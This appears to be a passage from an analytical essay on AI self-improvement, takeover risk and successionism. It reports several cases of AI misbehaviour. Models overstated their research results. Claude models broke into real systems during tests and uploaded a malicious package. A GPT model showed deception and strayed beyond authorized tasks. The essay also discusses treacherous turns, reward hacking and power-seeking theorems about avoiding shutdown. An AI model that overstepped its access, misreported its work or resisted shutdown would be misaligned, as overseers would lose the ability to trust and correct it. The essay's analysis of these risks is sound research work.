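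The quality of the final results doubled about every 14.6 months throughout the period, with no significant change in December 2025. Recent models have therefore become much quicker at reaching a good result, but the best result they can reach has improved at the same pace as before. Both matter for an intelligence explosion, because a system that quickly finds the easy improvements may still stop improving when they run out.

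Jaffe and Sherburn also had an AI check 540 of the models' final submissions against the literature. Most adjusted a known method or combined several, and some changed part of one. None contained a genuinely new component, and neither did about 1,600 further experiments from the most successful runs. But the human experts' submissions didn't either. The tasks evidently rewarded skillful use of known ideas, so the results can't show whether models are worse than people at inventing new ones.

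The tasks are also easier than real research because each has a clear score that the model can check quickly, and someone else has already chosen the problem. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. The models also evaluated their results less carefully than the best experts did. Those experts measured how much a score varied from run to run and ignored any improvement smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

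### Whether AI can invent methods and run a project

Epoch AI tested invention more directly in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked two models to devise a training method as good as one that people had recently developed, which the models had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both models' reports overstated what they had done. Two newer models did better but did not fully succeed. They already knew of the method, so their results are weak evidence of an ability to invent.

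An experiment by the AI company Prime Intellect had a similar outcome. The company had noticed that agents struggled to think of new ideas, perhaps because they paid too much attention to other people's solutions, so it tested Claude Fable 5, Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol without internet access. The models differed greatly in how well they chose, ran and interpreted experiments. None produced a fundamentally new method, and all the successful ingredients resembled ones in the literature.

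In his "normal technology" argument, Sayash Kapoor predicts slow progress outside well-defined tests, and a study of more open-ended work gives this some support. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions that scientists had already studied but not yet published on. The agents had to carry the research through to a finished paper, and the original scientists then reviewed the results. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) reports that the study came from CRUX, an evaluation project at Princeton University, and that the study's co-authors recorded their predictions before the agents began.

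The agents did all the engineering, but the scientists rejected both papers. A repeat with a different model and different tools failed in the same ways. Two questions are a very small sample, and scientists may be unusually demanding about a problem they have just solved themselves. The study still covers skills that TasteVal leaves out, such as deciding what an open question requires and whether the evidence answers it.

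AI companies describe more success inside their own laboratories. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that Sol carried out this later stage of training from a fairly vague instruction. It also reports Anthropic's statement that people make only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about the direction of its work, although Anthropic added in June 2026 that AI could not yet design its own successor without human help. The companies know most about their own research, but they benefit from appearing to be ahead. The small share of decisions that people still make may also include the most important ones.

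These results are compatible. By late 2026, AI could beat experts at using known methods to improve a known score, and at far lower cost. It had not matched people at inventing a training method or completing an open-ended project to a specialist's satisfaction. In the growth model, AI's ability to improve scores raises the supply of research labor. Its weakness at invention affects how soon progress slows, because a system that can only recombine existing ideas will eventually run out of good combinations.

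That weakness may not last. By then, AI had solved famous open problems in mathematics, where a computer can check whether a proof is correct. Ord notes that much recent progress in AI has come from training on tasks whose answers a program can verify, and that performance may level off where no such check exists. An experiment can verify whether a training method works, though slowly and at some expense, so invention in AI research may be easier to learn than good judgment about which questions are worth asking.

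### Whether the feedback is strong enough yet

In *The economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), Tom Cunningham and colleagues calculated how much AI would have to help its own development for progress in algorithms to sustain itself. Each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's performance on many tests into one score, would have to raise the effective amount of research by about 15 percent. From the speed-ups that companies had reported, Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual increase at about 9 percent, so AI was helping its own development, but not enough for progress to sustain itself. Jaffe and Sherburn compare the 15 percent threshold with their own results.

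That estimate left out research taste. If the trend in TasteVal also holds inside the leading companies, each additional point makes the computing power used for experiments about 15 percent more effective. With this effect included, progress would sustain itself under most of the values that Cunningham and colleagues consider reasonable, if AI directs every experiment and no research money goes to people. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into another forecasting model, the chance that improving taste alone would cause a runaway acceleration rose from 51 to 88 percent.

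They call these calculations naive extrapolations. Both assume that results from a single chip apply to research on thousands of chips, and the second also assumes that AI is improving just as fast at choosing problems, which TasteVal doesn't measure. The first result depends heavily on full automation. If a third of research spending still goes to people, progress sustains itself only under the more favorable half of the estimates, and under none of them once experiments take more than about 30 percent of spending. The papers that Kirgis and colleagues' reviewers rejected suggest that a laboratory still needed those people in mid-2026.

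## Whether the danger depends on a sudden explosion

Thorstad thinks his objections to explosive growth also weaken the case for fearing extinction. He reduces Bostrom and Yudkowsky's argument to three premises: self-improving AI will rapidly become far more intelligent than people, it could have almost any goal, and almost any goal would lead it to seek power and resources. He argues that without the first premise, people lose their original reason to think a machine with bad goals threatens humanity's existence. He applies this only to fears based on Bostrom and Yudkowsky's argument. Many effective altruists now rely on other arguments, in which AI could improve over years or decades and be developed by many competing companies.

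### Which premises need speed

As Bostrom recognized, his premise that one project may gain a decisive strategic advantage depends heavily on a quick takeoff. Suppose one company is six months ahead of its nearest rival. Its system is about 1.4 times as capable as the rival's if AI doubles in capability every year, but 64 times as capable if it doubles every month. Only the second lead looks large enough for the company to defeat everyone else.

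The claim that developers get a single attempt also depends partly on speed. In a slow takeoff, companies would build many systems, and engineers could study each failure before the next system arrived. The treacherous turn is a partial exception, because a machine might behave well for years while it waited for its opportunity.

The other premises are that an intelligent machine could have a worthless goal, that developers are likely to build such a machine, and that it would seek resources. These would be just as plausible if the takeoff lasted thirty years, but they explain only why a machine might try to take control. Bostrom relied on speed to explain why it would succeed. In a slower takeoff, the machine would face governments, armies and other AI systems about as capable as itself.

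Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Bostrom's institute, made this criticism from inside effective altruism in a 2018 talk and a 2020 interview with 80,000 Hours. He thought the classic arguments depended on a sudden jump from fairly limited AI to overwhelmingly powerful AI. If progress is gradual, weaker systems should show the same faults first. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) quotes his view that people should notice the problem "well before the point where it's catastrophic." Developers would then presumably stop building systems that kept failing that way. Garfinkel still favored much more work on AI safety, but he thought its supporters had not examined their main arguments closely enough.

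### Christiano's gradual takeoff

The safety researcher Paul Christiano thought the danger remained even though progress would probably be gradual. He expected gradual progress because, before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that is already valuable enough to change the economy.

In a passage that MacAskill and Moorhouse quote, Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. World output now grows by about 3 percent a year and doubles in about 24 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19 percent a year, and doubling in one requires 100 percent. A takeoff that Christiano calls slow could therefore be what Bostrom calls moderate, and it would still bring far faster growth than the world economy has ever had.

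Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes two ways such a world could go wrong. In the first, people use AI to pursue whatever they can measure. A police force might reduce reported crime instead of actual crime, and a company might increase its profits on paper. As AI takes over more of the work, the measurements reflect what people want less and less, and eventually nobody understands the system well enough to correct it. In the second, training produces some systems that seek influence because influence helped them score well. They behave usefully while society is stable, but many fail together during a crisis such as a war or natural disaster.

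Both stories could happen without one machine outpacing all the others. But they depend on people continuing to rely on systems they have had years to observe, so Christiano has to explain why experience would not lead them to stop. He answers that the systems would be useful and that competitors would be using them too. Carlsmith developed this answer in more detail.

### Carlsmith's six premises

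In his report for Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith distinguished five things that people often confuse: a fast takeoff, a break from past trends, a takeoff that leaves one group far ahead, an intelligence explosion, and a single system that improves itself. He thought each could make matters worse, but he did not assume any of them in his argument.

The argument concerns AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as research, hacking or military strategy. They make and carry out plans, and they understand what gaining power over people would allow them to do. The probabilities in the table are for events by 2070, and each assumes that the earlier premises are true.

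| Premise | Probability | All premises so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that would | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
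| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith warned that these numbers were unstable. Low and high guesses for the premises gave totals from about 1 to 40 percent, and a year later he raised his own total to more than 10 percent. By late 2026, AI agents could carry out long plans and beat experts at some research tasks, so a reader might treat the first two premises as certain. Doing so and leaving the other figures unchanged gives a total of about 10 percent.

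The speed of progress mainly affects the fourth and fifth premises, because gradual progress gives people more time to respond. Someone who was sure of gradual progress might lower their probabilities to 50 and 25 percent, which would halve the original total from about 5 percent to 2.5 percent.

Carlsmith uses a thought experiment to explain why people would use systems they had reason to distrust. Scientists breed chimpanzees cleverer than humans, keep them in a laboratory and reward them with food for solving problems. The chimpanzees can design vaccines, win elections for their users and plan military campaigns, but some would seize power if they had a good opportunity. In a pandemic, many people would want the chimpanzees' vaccine. Anyone who refused their help would lose to competitors who accepted it, so the chimpanzees could gain influence even if everybody knew the risk.

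Carlsmith also thought the early warnings Garfinkel described might not be enough. Noticing a fault is easier than repairing it, and developers may correct the behavior they see without correcting the goal behind it. Like Bostrom, he expected more capable systems to give fewer visible warnings. Some developers may also continue despite the warnings. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus on climate change in the 1980s, but emissions continued.

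He also gave examples on the other side. Countries have avoided human cloning, and fewer of them have nuclear weapons than many people expected in 1950. A trillion dollars of damage is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and governments might react to it with bans that would have been unthinkable before. A machine that seeks power may also lack the computers, money, factories or human help to get it. These are good reasons to think the fifth premise is far from certain.

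### Losing control without a takeover

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control even if no AI tried to take it. Economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas spread only if people repeat them. If AI can fill these roles more cheaply, institutions have less need to keep people satisfied.

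Each step could be attractive to whoever takes it. A company that replaces its managers with AI beats one that doesn't, and a government that taxes AI companies instead of workers collects more revenue. Changes in one area also weaken resistance in another. People who no longer earn wages have less money to influence politics, and a government that depends on AI companies has less reason to restrain them. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end with people permanently unable to influence their future, or even to get what they need to live.

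Countries that rely on oil revenue offer a partial comparison, since their governments depend less on taxing their citizens' work. Many are autocracies, but Norway has remained democratic, probably because it was a stable democracy with strong public institutions long before it found oil. People might likewise keep control if they set up fair ownership and voting rights before AI replaces their work.

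This argument doesn't depend on an explosion, a dominant machine or instrumental convergence. But it assumes that nearly every institution would fail people, and that the failure would last even though people could see it happening for years. Voters could tax AI, own shares in it or forbid it to make certain decisions while they still had the power. The main dispute is whether countries would accept the disadvantages of such limits if their rivals did not adopt them.

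### People who use AI to seize power

A person could also take control deliberately, with AI that works as intended. Dictators have always needed soldiers, police and officials, any of whom may refuse an order. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that loyal automated armies and bureaucracies would remove this restraint. A president might use them to stay in office, or a leading AI company might build its own force.

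They expect this danger to come before AI takeover, because AI could help people who already have money, authority and weapons seize power before it could do so alone. Better alignment wouldn't necessarily help. A machine that obeys its owner is safer from Bostrom's point of view but more useful to someone planning a coup, unless its designers make it refuse illegal orders.

An agreement to share power is easier to reach before anyone knows who will win. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that two countries with equal prospects would each prefer a guaranteed share of the world's resources to the same chance of getting everything. A country that already has superintelligence has little reason to share.

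A human seizure of power would be terrible but not necessarily an existential catastrophe, since past dictators have died and their regimes have fallen. A regime supported by AI systems whose loyalty never changed could last much longer. The danger therefore depends more on how widely people share control of AI than on how suddenly it improves.

### A century of change in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse do rely on speed, but mainly on the speed of technological progress as a whole. They think AI that could replace human researchers would more likely than not fit a century of that progress into ten years. This tenfold acceleration is far less than Bostrom's growth model predicts.

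To show why this would be dangerous, they compress the twentieth century by the same factor. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 would last 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real discussions, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier. Because people's minds and institutions would not speed up with the technology, the effect would resemble a century of ordinary progress in which everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

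They use the name "grand challenges" for developments that could change the expected value of the future by at least a thousandth, depending on how people handle them. Besides AI takeover, their list includes:

- **Destructive technologies**, such as engineered diseases, swarms of tiny armed drones and far larger nuclear arsenals. Even a defensive invention could start a war, because a country with perfect missile defense could attack without fear of retaliation.
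- **Concentrated power**, through coups or economic growth. If the American economy had grown half as fast from 1950 to 2020, it would have ended up about the size of Germany's.
- **Locked-in values**, if a regime uses surveillance and loyal AI to prevent later generations from changing course.
- **Digital minds**, whose moral and legal rights people would have to settle quickly.
- **Space**, where the first to arrive might claim enormous resources.
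- **Competitive pressures** that lead people to give up control or values they would rather keep.
- **Damage to public reasoning**, if AI misleads people faster than it informs them.
- **Abundance**, which could make everyone rich or benefit only a few owners.
- **Unforeseen developments**, since few people in 1925 could have predicted the problems of the next hundred years.

Most of these problems would not drive humanity extinct, and a slower world would face many of them too. The claim is that people would make more mistakes with less time to think. Thorstad's objections about growth are weaker against a tenfold acceleration than against an explosion. A stronger objection is that factories, clinical trials and regulators might hold technology back even if research went much faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse roughly allow for these obstacles, which nobody has measured, by assuming that ten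 times as much extra research effort would be needed.

### Whether useful power means dangerous ambition

Carlsmith's argument can do without an explosion, but it still needs a form of instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals would seek the same means. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad divides this idea into three claims of increasing strength:

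1. Power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
2. A wide range of intelligent agents would therefore be likely to pursue power.
3. They would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control.

The first claim is easy to accept, but only the third would lead to catastrophe. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he were certain to get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An AI would have to care very little about either to disempower humanity for the sake of its other goals.

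Carlsmith had already considered a similar objection, that most people don't seem to want power very much. He replied that most have little chance of getting it. Few people will spend their lives trying to build a billion-dollar company, but nearly everyone would cross the street to pick up a check for a billion dollars. Unlike the bank robbery, though, picking up the check harms nobody. Together, the two examples suggest that a capable AI would take power when doing so was easy, unless it had other values that weighed against harming people. The danger then depends largely on whether training can reliably instill those values.

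There is evidence that training can go wrong. Thorstad describes a program that was rewarded when it saw few dry tomato plants and learned to put a bucket over its head. Another learned to open chests with keys, but in a place full of keys it collected them and ignored the chests. But he argues that these were very simple systems, while language models understand a great deal about morality. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, whether it would give everyone tumors to find a cure for cancer faster. It refused and gave sensible reasons.

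That answer shows that the model understood the moral problem, but Carlsmith, like Bostrom, points out that understanding what people want is different from wanting it. The answer does weaken Bostrom's older picture of a programmer who writes a crude goal in code. Developers can now train a system on examples of good judgment, though it is still unclear how far its good behavior extends to situations unlike those in training.

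Thorstad's third claim may also be stronger than the argument needs. It concerns a wide range of agents, while Carlsmith requires only that some systems in use seek power. If 50 independently designed systems each had a 2 percent chance of being dangerous, the chance that at least one was dangerous would be 64 percent. The other systems could then help people contain it, which is an advantage of gradual progress. But if companies all used similar training methods, the systems would tend to share faults, and the safe ones might be too few to help.

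### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Several researchers have tried to establish instrumental convergence mathematically. The best-known result is by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal policies tend to seek power*. They model an agent that moves between states, each of which gives it a reward. A state has more power if it leaves the agent better placed to collect reward later, whatever the rewards turn out to be:

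Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

- **R(s)** is the reward for being in state s.
- **V(s)** is the most reward the agent can collect from s onward, including R(s).
- **γ** (gamma), between 0 and 1, shows how much the agent values a reward one step later compared with the same reward now.
- The average is over all the rewards that the states might have.

The formula gives an agent more power when it has more options. Suppose that every state's reward is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. An agent that has been shut down stays in one state forever, so its power is ½, the average reward. An agent in a room with exits to three states can stay in whichever is best, so its power is ¾, the average of the highest of three rewards.

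Turner and colleagues then ask which choice is best under most arrangements of the rewards. An agent choosing between shutdown and the room with three exits could end up in four places. Four different rewards can be arranged among those places in 24 ways, and shutdown gets the highest reward in six of them. An agent that cares mainly about the long run would therefore avoid shutdown in three-quarters of the arrangements, or in 99 percent if the room had 99 exits.

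Thorstad accepts the mathematics but makes three objections to what people infer from it. First, avoiding shutdown is far less extreme than disempowering humanity. An agent could keep its options open to help people, and the philosopher Dmitri Gallow has argued that removing humans might even reduce its options, because it would have fewer others to interact with.

Second, counting states can give absurd results. Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland," a large network of harmless states, such as counting different numbers of sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland has 12 states and the room has three exits, the highest reward falls in Dreamland in 80 percent of the arrangements. If the theorem predicts real behavior, developers could make AI safe by offering it Dreamland. But a sensible agent might see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same,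 in which case the number of states is a poor guide to what it will do.

Third, an agent acts on the values it has, not on every possible rearrangement of them. Garfinkel made a similar point about airplanes. If each of a plane's 100 windows can be open or shut, only one of about 10³⁰ arrangements has them all shut, but planes fly with their windows shut because engineers design them that way. Developers also choose how to train an AI, so its values are not drawn at random.

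*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár, 2023) partly answers the last objection. Krakovna and Kramár count only the goals that fit the rewards an agent received in training. Many of these goals agree about familiar situations but differ about new ones. If the agent then faces a new choice about shutdown, most of them still favor avoiding shutdown. But the proof assumes that training doesn't settle what the agent values in the new situation. If a system that learned to accept correction in a thousand situations also accepts it in the next one, the count is again misleading. The theorems identify a danger that developers have to train against, but they can't show how likely that training is to fail.

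### What AI systems did in 2026

Real systems provide some evidence on that question. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) reports four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

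Anthropic judged the behavior misaligned. The models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in these four cases, which don't include a separate one that British government testers reported. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) described a similar failure at another developer.

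In September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that it showed more deception and had more trouble staying within authorized tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

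These cases make GPT-4o's answer about cancer less reassuring, because a model can explain in conversation why harming people is wrong and still do damage while carrying out a task. The incidents also support a limited form of Thorstad's second claim, since the models gained access they were not supposed to have because it helped with their assignments. They are poor evidence that the models were seeking power for any longer-term purpose. The testers had asked them to attack computer systems and had misinformed them about where they were, so the failure may have been closer to carelessness than to a plan to gain power.

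Garfinkel's prediction was also fairly accurate. The faults appeared in systems that people could still stop, and OpenAI held back a product because of them. The same events fit Carlsmith's warning that noticing a fault is easier than repairing it, because companies kept building more capable models.

On the risk of extinction, the incidents mainly support Carlsmith's third premise, that it is hard to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways. If the incidents led a reader to raise the probability of that premise from 40 to 60 percent, Carlsmith's original estimate of the total risk would rise from about 5 percent to 8. The incidents provide much less evidence for the fifth premise, that such failures would grow until people could no longer correct them.

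## Whether it is the human species that must survive

Carlsmith's last premise was that a permanent loss of human power would be an existential catastrophe. He gave it a 95 percent probability, which leaves a small chance that the future would go well even if people lost power permanently. This is possible because Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe concerns intelligent life that began on Earth, and its potential, whether or not that life is human. People who want to prevent existential catastrophe can therefore disagree about whether *Homo sapiens* has to survive.

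### Four outcomes

| Outcome | Existential catastrophe on Bostrom's definition? | Does the human species end? |
|---|---|---|
| People die out and no intelligent life replaces them | Yes | Yes |
| People die out, but conscious successors flourish | No, if the successors realize most of humanity's potential | Yes |
| People survive under permanent oppression | Yes | No |
| People survive, but technology never advances much further | Yes | No |

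In his 2013 paper, Bostrom considered whether another intelligent species might evolve on Earth after humans died out. He still counted human extinction as a catastrophe in that case, because intelligence alone would not guarantee that the new species had anything worth valuing.

The second outcome divides people most. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), an essay by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, reports that Bostrom's institute sometimes distinguished "x-risk", a threat to all intelligent life from Earth, from "hx-risk", a threat to humans specifically. A future in which people vanish and happy machines inherit the galaxy would be a disaster only in the second sense, but it would be a disaster in both senses if the machines felt nothing or cared only about paperclips.

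The human species could end because a machine killed everyone, or because people chose over several generations to move their minds into computers. If equally good futures followed, neither would be an existential catastrophe on Bostrom's definition. So the murder of eight billion people might not count as one, although almost any moral theory would condemn it.

Oppression belongs in the category only if it is permanent, since humanity could still recover from a tyranny that lasted a thousand years.

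The fourth outcome, stagnation, is the hardest to accept as a catastrophe. Ten billion people might live contentedly with today's technology for as long as the planet allowed, but they would never settle space or create digital minds, which Bostrom thought held most of the potential. Ough notes that Bostrom was writing as early as 2001 about dangers that could interfere with humanity's ascent to a transhuman future. Gleiberman finds it somewhat paradoxical that failing to invent the dangerous technologies also counts as an existential risk. The definition is consistent, but anyone who thinks people can already live good lives has little reason to class stagnation with extinction.

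### Those who would accept successors

Several leading longtermists define "humanity" broadly. Greaves and MacAskill include any descendants with a moral status at least comparable to ours, even if they belong to another species or are not biological. Ord also includes new kinds of moral agents that people might create. The reasoning is that people matter because they can feel, understand and care about others, so a machine that could do the same would matter too.

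Even if the human species need not survive, it matters what succeeds it. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill wrote that if a superintelligence killed everyone, civilization would continue under the machine's values. He was therefore concerned with which civilization would continue, and thought a takeover could be terrible because those values might be worthless.

Shulman and Bostrom went further in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, describing "super-beneficiaries," digital minds that would get far more well-being than people do from the same resources. A world full of them would contain much more total well-being than one full of humans. Hendrycks points out that such a being is the "utility monster," which critics of utilitarianism invented to show that the theory has absurd results. If only total well-being matters, people should give all their resources to such a being.

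Shulman and Bostrom did not recommend that. They considered a division in which the digital minds receive 99.99 percent of resources and humans 0.01 percent. By a utilitarian standard, this would be about 99.99 percent as good as giving the digital minds everything. By an ordinary human standard, they thought it might be at least 90 percent as good as humans keeping everything, because the economy would have grown so much. Both sides should then prefer this division to a coin toss for the whole, which would give each an average of 50 percent.

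Hendrycks replies that the proportions still show whose interests come first, and he compares the human share to a terrarium. The size of that share depends on what is being divided. A ten-thousandth of the stars in the Milky Way would be about ten million stars, and a ten-thousandth of Earth's land would be an area roughly the size of Connecticut. The arrangement also requires the digital minds to keep a bargain that people could no longer enforce.

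### Those who think humanity has a claim to continue

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler gave a different reason to care about extinction in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013). He asks readers to imagine that they will live a full life, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. Most people would be dismayed, and many of their projects would seem pointless. A researcher who expects a cure for cancer to take fifty years, for example, would have little reason to keep looking for it.

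In a second case, which Scheffler takes from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, people stop having babies. Nobody dies early, but he expects much the same despair. He concludes that people's ability to find value in their own lives depends partly on their confidence that others will live after them.

Scheffler's argument doesn't require adding up future lives, so it avoids the disputes over Bostrom's arithmetic. But it gives a stronger reason to secure the next few centuries than the next billion years, since people already know that the Sun will eventually make Earth uninhabitable and carry on with their work anyway. It also gives more reason to preserve human traditions and projects than human biology. Digital successors who finished the cancer research and still played Bach would preserve much of what Scheffler thinks people care about, whereas a galaxy of blissful minds with no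 interest in anything humans had done would preserve very little.

Hendrycks defends a view more closely tied to actual people, "Eigenism," on which each individual should weigh another's well-being by how closely the two are connected. A parent may then put their own child before a stranger, and humanity may put itself before machines while still treating them decently. This matches how most people live, but the same weights could justify caring less about foreigners or people of another race. To avoid that, a defender has to explain why some connections matter morally and others do not.

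### Those who think extinction is bad for the people it kills

On a third view, the harm of extinction lies mainly in the deaths, pain and grief of people who exist. The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns defended a version in *What's Wrong with Human Extinction?* (2017). On this view, if a machine killed everyone, the wrong would be the same whether it left behind a thriving digital civilization or an empty planet. If everybody freely decided not to have children, and the last generation lived comfortably, extinction might not be wrong. Permanent oppression would still be terrible for each generation that suffered it, but comfortable stagnation would not be a catastrophe.

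### How people judge extinction

Parfit predicted that most people would see a bigger difference between peace and a war that kills nearly everyone than between that war and extinction. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested this prediction in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, one that kills 80 percent of people, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and total extinction worst then said which step was worse, from zero to 80 percent or from 80 to 100. Schubert and colleagues describe people who chose the second step as judging extinction "uniquely bad." The first step adds four times as many deaths, so these people must have been counting something besides deaths.

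Other participants read one of four variations. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. A third included a reminder that humanity could have a long future if anyone survived. In the last, survivors would have a very long future without war, crime or depression.

The samples were 1,251 people from the British public, 855 from the American public, 196 Oxford students and 71 people who named existential risk as their most important cause. Schubert and colleagues recruited the last group through the effective altruism newsletter and related social media groups. The table shows what share of those who gave the expected ranking found extinction uniquely bad.

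| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students | People focused on existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic question | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | | |
| Sterility instead of death | 47% | 29% | | |
| Reminder about the long-term future | 50% | 39% | | |
| Wonderful future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Parfit was right about most people's first answer, but that answer changes easily. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate victims and overlook the long-term consequences. The zebra results and the effect of the reminder support this. The sterility version, which is close to Scheffler's second case, gives his view only limited support, since most participants in both countries still thought the first step was worse. The share who thought the second step was worse was higher than in the basic question, but the increase was not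 statistically significant in the American sample (p = 0.059).

Describing a wonderful future had the largest effect, which suggests that the public, like Bostrom, cares about what kind of future humanity would lose. But that version also added that all human knowledge and culture would disappear forever in an extinction. Some participants may have reacted to that loss rather than to the happiness of future people.

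Schubert and colleagues also found that people who did better on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to judge extinction uniquely bad, and they suggest that careful thought may lead to this conclusion. The correlation is weak evidence for their suggestion, because people who do well on such tests differ from others in many ways. Most of the Oxford students still did not judge extinction uniquely bad when asked the basic question.

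Later surveys found similar concern about extinction but little willingness to make preventing it the top priority. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola et al., 2026) surveyed 185 Americans in 2022, 143 Chinese people in 2023 and 251 Americans in 2024. In each group, between 66 and 70 percent said extinction within the next century would be bad, between 6 and 10 percent said it would be good, and the rest said neither. When shown a list of reasons, participants evidently cared about more than the deaths, since the reasons they endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who died.

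The median American put the chance of extinction within a century at 5 percent, and thought it would have to reach 30 percent before preventing it should be society's highest priority. The median Chinese participant's figures were 15 and 40 percent. Even so, 63 percent of the first American group agreed that preventing extinction should already be the highest priority. When the second group had to rank eight goals, it came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

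Coleman and colleagues then tried to change these priorities. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, half first considered a threat to a city of one million people. This lowered the median probability at which they would put preventing extinction first from 20 percent to 9.5 percent, but they gave it no more priority over other causes than the control group did. In another experiment with 568 people, 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value lowered the median estimate of the chance of extinction from 12 percent to 5 percent but did not change priorities either. People who reject longtermist priorities are therefore not simply failing to calculate expected value. They may care more about those who are suffering now, a concern the experiments did not measure well.

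Both sets of studies described extinction as the end of all human life and did not include a future in which humanity had conscious successors. They can't show how many people would accept such a future, or whether the effective altruists who found extinction uniquely bad would change their answers if machines took humanity's place.

### The charge that effective altruists would hand over the future

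Williams thinks effective altruists are too willing to give the future to AI, and Hendrycks makes the case more fully. He argues that many people who shape AI at the leading companies lean toward utilitarianism, and that a utilitarian might accept some risk of human extinction for the sake of vast numbers of happy machines. He concedes that perhaps none of these people would endorse extinction itself, but he worries that they might have to choose between securing human survival and preserving the chance of an enormously happy future.

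Some writers close to the movement do favor giving AI great power. Hendrycks quotes the philosopher Matthew Adelstein, who has worked at the research group Forethought and wants to hand control to "philosophically reflective AIs" because he thinks they are more likely to answer moral questions correctly. Hendrycks also quotes Forethought's Tom Davidson, who wrote that "human takeover might be worse than AI takeover." Hendrycks acknowledges that Davidson was comparing AI with a single human dictator, so the remark is not an argument against democracy.

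The best-known people who openly welcome humanity's replacement are technologists outside effective altruism. According to Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), Google co-founder Larry Page reportedly called efforts to protect humanity from AI "speciesist." Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, said that "we should not resist succession." Accelerationists such as Guillaume Verdon want more intelligence in the universe, whether or not it is happy. In October 2026, Elon Musk wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for a "biological bootloader" (a bootloader is the small program that starts a computer). *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) reports that many readers took him to mean that machines should replace people.

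Nobody has good figures on how common such views are. Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley, estimates that about 10 percent of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because AI would be morally superior, and another 5 percent because it would be fitter to survive. These are rough guesses, and they concern the industry rather than effective altruists. According to openparliament.ca, the AI researcher David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee that some people in the industry want AI to replace humanity.

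Other people in the industry seem resigned. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes a developer at a large AI company who expected a benevolent AI to rule people permanently. He did not prefer this, but thought it much better than everyone dying. Teslo, who had been in San Francisco for three weeks, found the attitude common there. Accepting machine rule as the least bad outcome is different from wanting people to disappear, so counting both as support for replacement would exaggerate how much support there is.

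In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026) uses a much broader category, pro-extinctionism. It includes both people who want separate machines to displace humanity and people who want to become posthuman themselves, for example by uploading their minds, if they expect the new beings to take over from biological humans. Some in the second group say ordinary people could live alongside posthumans, but Torres thinks this would not last, because ordinary people would be useless and would consume resources that posthumans wanted.

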